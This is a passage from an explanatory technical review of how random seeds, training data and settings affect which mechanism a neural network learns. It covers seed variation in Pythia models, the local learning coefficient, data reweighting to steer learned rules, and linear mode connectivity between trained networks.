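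A successful addition model and a failing one might both line up matching digits, add them and carry. The failing model's attention might just become too imprecise beyond 35 digits. Zhao and colleagues did not examine the models' internal mechanisms, so their results show how often runs succeed or fail but not how often they learn a particular mechanism.

A single cluster can also contain several mechanisms. Gatmiry and colleagues trained four-layer sorting models with 50 seeds. When all layers started at the same scale, some models needed two attention layers, some three and some all four. All of these models could sort longer lists, so the difference would not have shown in their scores. The link between score and mechanism can also disappear when the architecture changes. With two heads per layer instead of one, two-layer models could sort much longer lists whether or not they used the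 second layer.

To measure how often runs learn a particular mechanism, researchers must therefore test for it in every run or use an easier measure that has been checked against such a test. Li, Guo and Andreas used early errors as such a measure to classify their permutation models.

### Fifty Pythia runs

Language models trained on ordinary text are a better guide to what happens when the data isn't designed to be ambiguous. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine runs with new seeds to the original run at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the initial weights and the way documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences.

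Most runs trained similarly. Average scores on multiple-choice tests were close and began to improve at about the same time, around step 1,000. Probes for seven kinds of information, including parts of speech and sentence structure, also gave similar results across seeds.

Individual answers were much less stable. The researchers compared each run's answers with those of the original run using Cohen's kappa,

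$$\kappa=\frac{a-c}{1-c},$$

where $a$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $c$ is the share expected by chance. On two of the tests, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled near 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Similar average scores can therefore hide a good deal of disagreement, though this alone doesn't tell us whether the models work differently inside.

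Of the 50 runs, only seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model had a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and only they had sudden spikes in training loss. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) identifies the same two runs from their output probabilities, which were unusually far from those of the other seeds.

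van der Wal and colleagues could also see the problem in statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. They fitted a model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. The stable runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers left the usual path well before their scores fell. This was not a practical early warning, however, because the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably.

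These outliers are better described as failed training runs than as runs that found another algorithm. Studies of mechanisms in the same models give more mixed results. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* reports that the growth of attention to the previous token had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds at the same model size, but the layer where this attention was strongest varied.

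### Whether larger models diverge less

The evidence that scale reduces divergence is strongest for models' outputs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five Pythia seeds at each model size. The seeds' predictions became more alike until about step 256, while the models were learning little more than how common each word is. The predictions then diverged until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models' predictions ended about as different as they had been at the start.

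All of these models kept getting better at prediction, even while they grew apart. They agreed more on common and grammatical words than on rare words and nouns. Fehlauer and colleagues included the outlier seed 3 among their five seeds at 410 million parameters. This probably made the largest models look less alike than is typical, so the true trend towards agreement may be somewhat stronger than the measured one.

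Zhao and colleagues trained models to form English questions, using 80 seeds per configuration. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on unfamiliar questions. Of the six-layer models trained on the same mixture of sentences, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models therefore varied more from seed to seed, although each run was more consistent internally. Bali and colleagues found a similar tendency in attention heads, with the largest differences between layers in their deeper models.

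These results may be compatible if size affects two things. A model must be large enough to learn a mechanism at all, so the smallest models can agree because they all fail. Above that size, more capacity may make one outcome more reliable, as in the Qwen and addition experiments, or may let each run consistently apply one of two rules, as with English questions. If the data favor neither rule, there is no obvious reason why even larger models would all learn the same one.

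There is little evidence about seed variation in larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training briefly on artificial data before ordinary pretraining helps language models. Because of the cost, its main experiments use one run per configuration, with three seeds for a 3-billion-parameter model. Scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 percentage points across the three runs without artificial data. The effect of adding the artificial data ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across seeds, so one seed was not enough to tell whether it was positive or negative.

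The other study had more seeds but measured a different kind of divergence, in which the training loss rises sharply and stays high. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) reports that this became more common in larger models when the training data contained noise. On clean data, none of the 20 seeds diverged this way at any size tested. Neither study compares the mechanisms that successful runs learned, so it remains unknown whether those mechanisms become more uniform at billions of parameters.

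### How many seeds are enough

If a mechanism has rate $p$, the chance that none of $n$ independent seeds yields it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose all $n$ seeds agree. The largest combined rate of all other mechanisms that this result leaves plausible at the 95% level comes from setting the expression equal to 0.05:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Seeds, all agreeing | Chance of missing a mechanism with a 10% rate | 95% upper bound on all rivals together |
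|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3% |

If all $n$ runs learn the same mechanism, the 95% upper bound on the rate of any other mechanism is roughly $3/n$ for large $n$. Five matching runs are compatible with another mechanism appearing almost half the time. If the true rates of the two types of sorting model are 26% and 74%, researchers who train five seeds would get only one type about 22% of the time and might report that the seed makes no difference. They would need 299 seeds to have a 95% chance of finding a mechanism that appears in 1% of runs.

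The calculation assumes independent runs, but Li and colleagues' 15 bracket runs per configuration shared five sets of initial weights. If the initial weights alone determined the rule, 15 matching runs would provide no more evidence than five.

It also assumes that the test detects a rival algorithm whenever one appears. If the test detects it only half the time, the chance of missing it in every run becomes $(1-p/2)^n$, and the upper bound on $p$ from 30 seeds rises from about 10% to 19%.

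The table below gives rates from individual settings. In each row, the researchers fixed the architecture, training settings and data source. The last column gives the 95% Wilson confidence interval for each rate or, where the count is zero, the upper bound described above.

| Study and model | Also held fixed | Result | Plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatmiry and colleagues, sorting, 2 layers | data order | 26 of 100 need both attention layers | 18–35% |
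| Zhao and colleagues, counting, 2 layers | nothing | about 25% of 250 fail at length 60 | 20–31% |
| Li and colleagues, English questions, 6 layers | nothing | 53 of 79 favor the main clause's auxiliary | 56–76% |
| Petty and Frank, English questions | nothing | 0 of 10 follow the main-clause rule | 0–26% |
| Li, Guo and Andreas, permutations, GPT-2 | starting weights | about half of up to 12 compute parity early | roughly 25–75% |
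| Chughtai and colleagues, group multiplication | nothing | 0 of 50 use the six-dimensional representation | 0–6% |
| McCoy, Min and Linzen, BERT on HANS | pretrained weights | 100 runs score from 5% to 55% | no clear groups to count |
| van der Wal and colleagues, Pythia-410M | nothing | 2 of 10 have loss spikes and low accuracy | 6–51% |

The rows of the table measure different things. The figures for sorting, permutations and group multiplication describe what happens inside the models, those for English questions describe the rule a model follows, and those for counting and Pythia are failure rates. An average over the table would therefore be meaningless. Even the two experiments on English questions give rates that do not overlap, because their models had different training objectives.

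## What tips a run towards one solution

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, something other than the loss must determine which one a run learns. One candidate, from singular learning theory, is the volume of weight space around each solution. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weights compute the same function. The theory describes an idealized learner, and real training runs differ from it in ways that mean the seed can affect which solution is learned.

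### The room around a solution

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this room. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings near a solution $w^*$ whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's own. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC, written $\lambda$, by how quickly this volume shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. In the simplest case,

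$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

Two losses that each depend on only two weights show how $\lambda$ varies with the shape of the low-loss region. For $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the region is a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. For $w_1^2w_2^4$, the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the region is a cross, and $\lambda=1/4$. Dividing the tolerance $\epsilon$ by 16 shrinks the disc to a sixteenth of its area but the cross only to about half. For an ordinary bowl-shaped loss with $d$ weights, $\lambda=d/2$. A neural network's LLC can be far lower because many changes to its weights hardly affect its outputs.

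### From volume to odds

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It starts with a prior density $\varphi(w)$ over all settings and, after seeing $n$ examples, gives each setting a posterior probability proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$, where $L_n$ is the training loss. The total for a region $U$ around a solution is

$$Z_n(U)=\int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

Weights whose loss exceeds the solution's by much less than $1/n$ count almost fully in this total, and weights whose loss exceeds it by much more than $1/n$ hardly count. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy:

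$$F_n(U)=nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

The whole number $m$ describes a finer detail of the region's shape, and the last term stays bounded as $n$ grows. For two solutions $A$ and $B$, the leading terms give

$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}=F_n(B)-F_n(A)\approx n(L_B-L_A)+(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)\log n.$$

If the two losses are equal, only the LLC term remains, and the learner prefers the solution with the lower LLC.

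Suppose that $n=200{,}000$, the size of the bracket training set, and that $B$'s LLC is higher by 2. Since $\log n$ is about 12.2, the log odds against $B$ are 24.4, or about 40 billion to one. If training runs were draws from this posterior, no experiment of realistic size would produce $B$. Yet bracket models trained with the same settings learned different rules.

A near tie could explain this only by coincidence, since a three-to-one split corresponds to an LLC difference of just 0.09. The bounded terms could also offset a larger difference, but for an LLC difference of 2 they would have to nearly cancel a factor of 40 billion. Equal loss is a strict condition as well. Lowering $B$'s loss by 0.00012 per example would cancel its disadvantage, and a model gains about that much by raising the probability of each right answer from 0.9998 to 0.9999. Two bracket models that both label every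 familiar string correctly may therefore not have equal loss.

Alternatively, training may not draw from the posterior. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found a case where the formula described the posterior well but training behaved differently. Their small network compressed six inputs into two hidden dimensions, and its solutions formed polygons when plotted. The hexagon had a lower loss than the pentagon but a higher LLC (8.5 versus 7). The formula predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and when the researchers sampled from the posterior, they found the switch between 600 and 700. But they never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even with 1,000 examples. This may be because the two regions are far apart or separated by a barrier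 of high loss. The runs started near simpler solutions, so they don't show how often random initial weights would lead straight to the hexagon.

### How far training resembles Bayesian sampling

There is a mathematical reason to expect some resemblance between sampling from the posterior and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the batch-by-batch training used throughout these experiments. SGD takes noisy steps because each batch is a random sample. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), if the steps and batches are small and the noise varies slowly from one weight setting to another, SGD approximates Langevin diffusion, a process that, over a long enough time, visits weights in proportion to their probability under a version of the posterior.

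A training run may be much too short to sample more than one solution. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyzes a run that has reached one optimum and fluctuates around it. Such a run can sample the weights near that optimum thoroughly without ever reaching a distant solution.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether SGD resembles Bayesian sampling. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of small image and text classifiers and counted how often the copies learned each function, meaning each pattern of answers on a test set. These frequencies correlated strongly with the functions' Bayesian probabilities. The optimizer and batch size had smaller effects.

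This is good evidence that training and Bayesian sampling favor broadly the same functions, but weaker evidence about how runs split between two solutions. The Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the data ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, so the correlation could be strong even if training reversed a 70–30 preference between two likely functions. Mingard and colleagues also estimated those probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and did not test transformers.

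Other experiments found a clear difference between drawing weights at random and training by gradient descent. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated the typical test accuracy of a network whose weights are redrawn at random until it makes no training errors. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, such a network got 28.5% of test images right, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%, so the gap narrowed from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points. These networks only had weights of +1 and −1, so the size of the gap may differ in ordinary networks.

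*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that good generalization can depend on gradient descent in matrix factorization, a simplified model of network training. When the network is wide compared with its depth, the solutions that generalize well don't make up most of the solution space by volume.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) explains why the starting point can matter even if training does favor a low LLC. Larsson considers a process with very small steps that has reached zero loss and keeps moving because of noise. In the example of the cross, the LLC is 1/2 along the arm where $w_1=0$ and 1/4 along the arm where $w_2=0$. A run that starts on the first arm drifts to the crossing and then stays on the second arm.

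In general, Larsson expects a run to end in the region with the lowest LLC that it can reach without leaving the zero-loss weights. If a solution with a lower LLC lies on a separate piece of the zero-loss set, the run never reaches it. Two seeds could therefore enter different pieces and stay there, however large the difference in LLC. Larsson derives the motion within each region but uses only a heuristic argument to join the regions into one path. He also assumes that the loss is smooth and that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which SGD's noise need not be.

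### Strings that are hard for one rule

The LLC depends on the training data as well as the network. Wang and Murfet used this to change how often models learned each bracket rule. They wanted to know which training strings would raise the LLC of Nested, which requires correct nesting, or of Equal-Count, which only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets.

Their tool is the susceptibility of a solution to a string $x$. It comes from weights sampled near the solution:

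$$\chi_x=-\text{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \ell_x-L\right].$$

Here $\phi$ is the loss at the sampled weights minus the loss at the solution, $\ell_x$ is the loss on string $x$, and $L$ is the average loss over all strings. The average of $\phi$ is proportional to the usual estimate of the LLC.

Suppose three equally likely samples have $\phi$ values of 1, 2 and 3, and $\ell_x-L$ values of 3, 2 and 1. The covariance is $10/3-4=-2/3$, so the susceptibility is $+2/3$. Adding copies of $x$ to the data makes the first sample less probable, because it does worst on $x$. That sample also has the lowest $\phi$, so the average $\phi$ rises, and so does the estimated LLC. In this sense, a string with positive susceptibility is hard for the solution.

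For small changes to the data, the effects of different strings add up. If $dh$ lists the changes in the strings' weights and $\chi$ is the table of susceptibilities, with one row per solution, the averages change by

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh.$$

Wang and Murfet choose the change $d\mu$ they want and solve this equation for the smallest $dh$ that would produce it, a method they call patterning. If the two rows are uncorrelated and equally large, the $dh$ that favors Nested gives each string extra weight in proportion to its susceptibility gap, $\chi_x^{EQ}-\chi_x^{N}$.

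One analysis measured 1,024 training strings in 30 of the bracket models that Li and colleagues had trained. It averaged the three models with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy, all about 91%, to represent Nested, and the three with the lowest, at 11%, 0.1% and 0%, to represent Equal-Count. Two kinds of string stood out.

| Kind | Example | Depth after each symbol | Harder for |
|---|---|---|---|
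| almost nested | `(())))` | 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | Nested |
| almost equal | `)))(()` | −1, −2, −3, −2, −1, −2 | Equal-Count |

An almost nested string is a correctly nested string with two extra closing brackets at the end. An almost equal string has two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and its depth is below zero for at least as many steps as it is above zero. Both rules label all these strings False, so adding them gives a model no direct evidence about which rule is right.

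For the second kind, Wang and Murfet used False strings because they were easier to describe. The strings with the most extreme gaps in that direction were True strings with no obvious pattern, but the False strings they chose were nearly as extreme.

### Retraining on the changed data

Wang and Murfet generated thousands of new strings of each kind and used them to replace randomly chosen False strings in the original data. They then trained 100 models on each dataset, one for each combination of ten seeds and ten data orders.

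| Dataset | Strings added | False strings removed | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | none | none | 0.310 |
| with almost nested strings | 18,300, two copies each | 36,600 | 0.004 |
| with almost equal strings | 19,000, four copies each | 67,100 | 0.497 |

On the original data, most models learned Equal-Count and some learned Nested. With the almost nested strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. This would be a large shift even if they counted as only ten independent runs, one per seed. The almost equal strings moved the models towards Nested, as intended, but many still learned Equal-Count.

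To check the reason, Wang and Murfet estimated the LLCs of 15 of the original models on all three datasets. As planned, the almost nested strings raised the LLC substantially in models close to Nested and hardly changed it in models close to Equal-Count.

The almost equal strings worked, but not as intended. They were meant to raise the LLC of Equal-Count, but the LLC fell in all the models, and it fell much further in those close to Nested. This lowered Nested's LLC relative to Equal-Count's, so the retrained models are still consistent with the theory that the solution with the lower LLC wins. But the susceptibilities had predicted the wrong change for Equal-Count.

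Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data, which replaced two thirds of the False strings, may have been too large for a calculation that assumes tiny changes. They attribute the weaker effect of the almost equal strings to how common such strings already were. Among 100,000 random strings, about 3,700 are almost equal and only about 500 are almost nested, so the dataset with extra almost nested strings increased their number by a much larger factor.

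The experiment shows that the choice of familiar strings can change which rule most seeds learn. The reason is less clear, because the added strings change every step of training as well as the LLCs. Repeating randomly chosen False strings just as often would have shown how much of the shift comes from the particular strings and how much from having fewer different ones.

### Speeding up and blocking induction heads

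Wang and Murfet also applied the method to a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and about 3 million weights. Here they tried to control whether one circuit formed, rather than which of two rules won. They computed the susceptibility of each head to each token, giving 16 numbers per token, and looked for the main patterns of variation. The second strongest pattern picked out tokens that continue a sequence from earlier in the text, such as those in a rare biological term when it appears again. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) had found in *Embryology of a Language Model* that the overall organization of these susceptibilities was very similar across four seeds of this model.

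Wang and Murfet then retrained the model with the loss on those tokens weighted by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four seeds for each weight. A weight of 1 is ordinary training. At weight 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At weights 2 and 4, they formed earlier and matched repeated sequences more strongly. Models with ordinary training typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained at weight 4 often had three.

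This outcome is less surprising than the bracket result, because training is unlikely to build a circuit for predicting repeated sequences if doing so doesn't lower the loss. The experiment is more useful as evidence that the susceptibilities had identified the right tokens, though finding them took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once.

In a later application to a much larger model, changing the data had a larger effect than the spread between seeds. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted the training data of a reward model with 9 billion weights. A reward model scores answers so that a language model can learn which ones people prefer, and it often favors long or heavily formatted answers. On test pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, average accuracy over five seeds rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. The standard deviation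 between seeds was 1.2 points before the change and 2.5 after. Accuracy fell by 14 points on pairs where the better answer was the more elaborate one, so part of the gain came from weakening a preference that had sometimes helped.

### Varied data and the positional shortcut

Wang and Murfet measured trained models to decide how to change the data. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) instead derived from theory which data would lead a transformer to learn an induction head.

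In their task, each sequence contains some filler tokens, a trigger, an output token, the same number of fillers, and the trigger again. The model has to repeat the output token. With three fillers in each gap, the sequence is `x x x T O x x x T` and the answer is `O`. An induction head finds the answer by looking for the token after the earlier `T`. A positional shortcut attends from position 9 to position 5 and copies whatever token is there. Both give the right answer on every training sequence because the two gaps are always equal. When the gaps differ, as in `x T O x x x x x T`, the shortcut returns the filler at position 5.

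Let $q_\ell$ be the share of training sequences with $\ell$ fillers in each gap. The outcome depends on

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

The numerator reflects the strongest positional link. Sequences with three fillers strengthen the link from position 9 to 5, and those with four strengthen the link from 11 to 6, so varied lengths spread the positional signal over many links. The denominator reflects the induction head, which gains from sequences of every length because it matches the same trigger in all of them. Longer sequences contribute less because attention starts out spread evenly over more tokens.

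If every gap has three fillers, $R=1$. If the number of fillers is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 8, $R$ is about 0.27, and for 10 to 15 it is about 0.20. Longer sequences therefore favor the induction head even when the number of different lengths stays the same. Having more kinds of trigger makes the induction head harder to learn, because each kind provides only part of the signal. Kawata and colleagues proved that with $N$ kinds of trigger, the model learns an induction head when $R$ is below a threshold proportional to $1/N$. When $R$ is above a second threshold of the same order, the shortcut makes the model fail on some sequences.

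Longer sequences also take more computation to process. The mixture that brings $R$ down to $1/N$ with the least computation uses gaps of 1 to $N$ fillers, each with a probability proportional to its length. For four kinds of trigger, gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 fillers have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

The proof can't explain how different initial weights affect the result, because it starts all the weights at zero. It also covers only a one-layer model that receives the previous token as part of its input, with a single large update to each set of weights. When Kawata and colleagues trained ordinary three-layer transformers, more varied lengths again favored the induction head, but the change was more gradual. The seed would probably matter most in the middle of that range, just as Qin and colleagues' question models divided between rules when their sentences were more evenly mixed.

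### Seed, data and regularization together

Mingard and colleagues treat the probability that training finds a function as the size of its basin of attraction, the set of initial weights that lead to it. On this view, the seed picks a starting point, while the data and training settings determine what share of starting points leads to each solution. With the almost nested strings, nearly every starting point led to Equal-Count, so changing the seed rarely changed the rule.

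Training settings can also affect which solutions are easy to reach. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the LLC of an image classifier, but did not test whether its algorithm changed. Weight decay strongly affected the bracket rules. Larsson's analysis suggests this may be because weight decay still pushes a run along the zero-loss region towards smaller weights after the loss has reached zero. The scale of the initial weights matters too, as in the sorting experiment of Gatmiry and colleagues.

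How these causes combine is less clear. Li and colleagues varied weight decay on one bracket dataset, while Wang and Murfet varied the dataset, so neither experiment shows whether strong weight decay would cancel or amplify the effect of the almost nested strings. Wang and Murfet's grid of ten seeds and ten data orders could help separate the effects of initial weights and data order, but they reported only the combined results for each dataset.

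## Comparing trained networks by interpolation, stitching and alignment

Larsson's analysis suggests that two seeds can lead into separate low-loss regions. A researcher can look for a gap between these regions without knowing how either model works. The simplest way is to mix the two models' weights and test whether the mixtures still do the task. Other methods join the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, or compare the vectors that two models produce for the same inputs. These methods all take far less work than reverse engineering every run, but their results are easy to overinterpret.

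### The line between two models

Two models with the same architecture have the same list of weights, so one can average them weight by weight. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two lists, the mixture

$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B$$

moves in a straight line from model B to model A as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the same mixture of the two models' own losses:

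$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{\alpha}\left[L(\theta_\alpha)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\right].$$

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.40, model B has a loss of 0.44, and the loss peaks at 0.62 halfway between their weights. Their average loss is 0.42, so the barrier is 0.20. Researchers call two models linearly connected when the barrier is close to zero.

Juneja and colleagues used a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line. If the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.40, 0.30, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.40, the ordinary barrier is zero because no point has a higher loss than the ends. The convexity gap is 0.06 because the loss at the third point is 0.06 higher than at the second and fourth.

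### Clusters among fine-tuned text classifiers

Juneja and colleagues measured these gaps in three sets of fine-tuned BERT models. They took the 100 MNLI models of McCoy, Min and Linzen, and fine-tuned another 100 on QQP, where a model decides whether two questions are duplicates, and 48 on CoLA, where it decides whether an English sentence is acceptable. For each pair of models on the same task, they measured the loss on 512 examples at steps of a tenth along the line between them. They then used spectral clustering to group models with small gaps between them.

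| Task and score | Familiar test: larger cluster, smaller cluster | Diagnostic test | Diagnostic score: larger cluster, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4%, 83.9% | HANS pairs where lexical overlap fails | 30.1%, 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 score | 0.879, 0.872 | questions with reordered words | 0.436, 0.424 |
| CoLA, correlation with the right labels | 0.601, 0.600 | sentences from other linguistics papers | 0.537, 0.576 |

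The clusters were based only on the loss on familiar examples, yet the two MNLI clusters performed very differently on HANS. None of the 12 models in the smaller cluster scored above about 16% on these pairs. Juneja and colleagues think these models treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words. The other 88 models followed the constituent shortcut more often. A model can follow that shortcut only if it recognizes phrases, so these models seem to use some syntax.

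Based on the sizes, averages and spreads of the two MNLI clusters, cluster membership accounts for only an estimated 29% of the variance in these HANS scores. A model's position relative to the two cluster centres predicts its score better, with a correlation stronger than 0.65. The evidence from the other tasks is weaker, because the QQP clusters differed by only 0.012 on the diagnostic test and the smaller CoLA cluster was a single model.

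The MNLI clusters help show whether the runs learned different strategies or applied one strategy with varying strength, which the HANS scores left open. If two models differed only in how much weight they gave to evidence about word order, mixtures of the two would give that evidence intermediate weight, and the loss would probably not rise. The barriers therefore suggest that the 12 models differ from the rest in some further way. But among the other 88, barriers were small even though HANS scores had a standard deviation of 11 points, so varying strength remains a good explanation for most of the runs.

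The clusters may also partly reflect how well each run learned its task. On QQP, the score on familiar questions tracked the convexity gaps more closely than the diagnostic score did. The clusters are less likely to result from some runs lagging behind others in training. When Juneja and colleagues followed QQP models through fine-tuning, some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further into it.

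Whether clusters appear depends on the pretrained model and the training procedure. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, showed barriers of similar size without clear clusters. When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's new classifier first and the rest of the network afterwards, the barriers shrank and the clusters mostly disappeared.

### Barriers and shared mechanisms

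In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) tried to generalize this link between barriers and strategies. They count two models as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. For example, changing the background should affect a model that recognizes planes by the sky behind them, but not one that recognizes them by shape. They conjecture that if no straight low-loss path connects two models, even after allowing for the architecture's symmetries, the models are mechanistically dissimilar.

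To test this, the researchers added a small box to photographs, with its position indicating the correct label. Image classifiers trained with the box relied on it, and classifiers trained without it ignored it. A curved low-loss path could connect the two kinds of model, but a straight one could not. The researchers also fine-tuned models that relied on the box on photographs without it. With a low learning rate, the models usually stayed linearly connected to their starting point and kept using the box. With a high learning rate, a loss barrier separated them from their starting point, and they responded differently to the box.

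These models differed because of their training data, so the experiment does not show that seeds alone have this effect. The definition of a mechanism is also closer to a rule than to an algorithm, so the two kinds of permutation model would count as similar even though they compute different intermediate quantities.

The conjecture does not cover models that do connect, and these can still give different answers. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of methods for merging models, reports a barrier of only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy between two fine-tuning runs whose answers differed in 8.3% of cases. The model halfway between them differed from one run in 4.2% of cases and from the other in 4.7%, so the answers changed gradually along the line.

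A barrier can also have a cause other than a difference in strategy. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights with different data orders. Some had eight layers but no nonlinear steps, so each could compute only a linear map followed by a choice of label. The barrier between these networks was 0.06 percentage points of test error when they were trained with SGD, but 73.8 points with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. Two linear classifiers of handwritten digits that are both more than 90% accurate are unlikely to differ enough in strategy to explain a barrier that large.

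That result does not refute the conjecture, because Altıntaş and colleagues interpolated the weights without first correcting for symmetries. But it does show that a barrier measured this way is not enough to establish that two networks use different mechanisms. In a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training cut the barrier under Adam from 2.9 points to 0.2.

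### Aligning networks with different starting weights

Interpolation is most informative for models that share a starting point, such as the fine-tuned BERTs. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connections typically require either shared early training or a correction for symmetries. Otherwise, two networks can show a large barrier just because their neurons are in a different order.

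A network can compute $|x|$ with two hidden neurons by adding $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$. The neurons' incoming weights are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. Another run might learn the same two neurons in the opposite order, with incoming weights of −1 and 1. Averaging the two networks gives incoming weights of 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every $x$. Swapping the neurons in one network before averaging makes the two sets of weights identical, which removes the loss barrier between them.

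Weight matching is one way to reorder the neurons in one network so that they line up with those in another. In each layer, it scores every possible pair of neurons, one from each network, by how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are. It then picks the one-to-one matching with the highest total score. Reordering one layer also rearranges the weights of neighbouring layers, so the algorithm goes through the layers repeatedly until the matching stops changing.

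An optimistic conjecture is that independently trained networks are generally linearly connected after the right reordering. *BUMP* (2026) recounts that the matching algorithms known as Git Re-Basin first supported this conjecture, but only in networks with layer normalization and layers 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Later work extended the result to other kinds of normalization. Transformers were harder to connect, but *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) describes a permutation method for BERT models that lowered the barrier on six of eight language tasks after fine-tuning.

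Reordering heads and neurons isn't enough to align two transformers, because their residual streams can also differ by a rotation. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, searched for both the order and the rotation. They got the best results by training the alignment to lower the loss of mixtures near the midpoint. The table gives the barriers for six-layer transformers with different initial weights.

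| Alignment | Image classifiers (CIFAR-10) | Small GPT-2 models |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| matching activations | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| matching weights, with a rotation | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| trained, reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| trained, with a rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Every permitted transformation leaves the model's function unchanged, so training the alignment only chooses among equivalent versions of the same model and cannot force two different solutions together. The zero barrier between the image classifiers is therefore good evidence that the seeds had led to the same low-loss region. The evidence is less clear for the language models, which have a barrier of 0.41. At the worst point on the line between them, the interpolated model gives the right next token about a third less probability than the original models do, on a geometric average.

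Attention heads have a further freedom that this method did not fully use. For any invertible matrix $U$,

$$(W_QU^\top)(W_KU^{-1})^\top=W_QW_K^\top,$$

so a head can change both matrices without changing its attention pattern. The same holds for the matrices that determine what the head copies. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, studied how these freedoms depend on the way a model encodes position. In ordinary attention, such changes and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries, apart from exceptional settings of the weights. Rotary encoding, which many recent language models use, places a position-dependent rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$. Tran and colleagues proved that only a much smaller set of matrices $U$ then leaves the attention pattern unchanged. For a head of width 64, $U$ has 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096.

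This freedom inside each head can hide a low-loss path between two networks. In one test, Tran and colleagues gave copies of a trained six-layer model new random weights in the first attention layer and retrained only that layer. Matching the heads alone left between 62% and 91% of the original loss barrier. Also aligning the matrices inside each head left about 7% to 11%.

When they gave the whole model new random weights, however, they found linear connections only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text collections, barriers remained after every alignment they tried. Tran and colleagues point out that this can't prove the models are disconnected, because nobody has a complete list of a deep transformer's symmetries across all its layers, and no known method can confirm that a search has found the best alignment.

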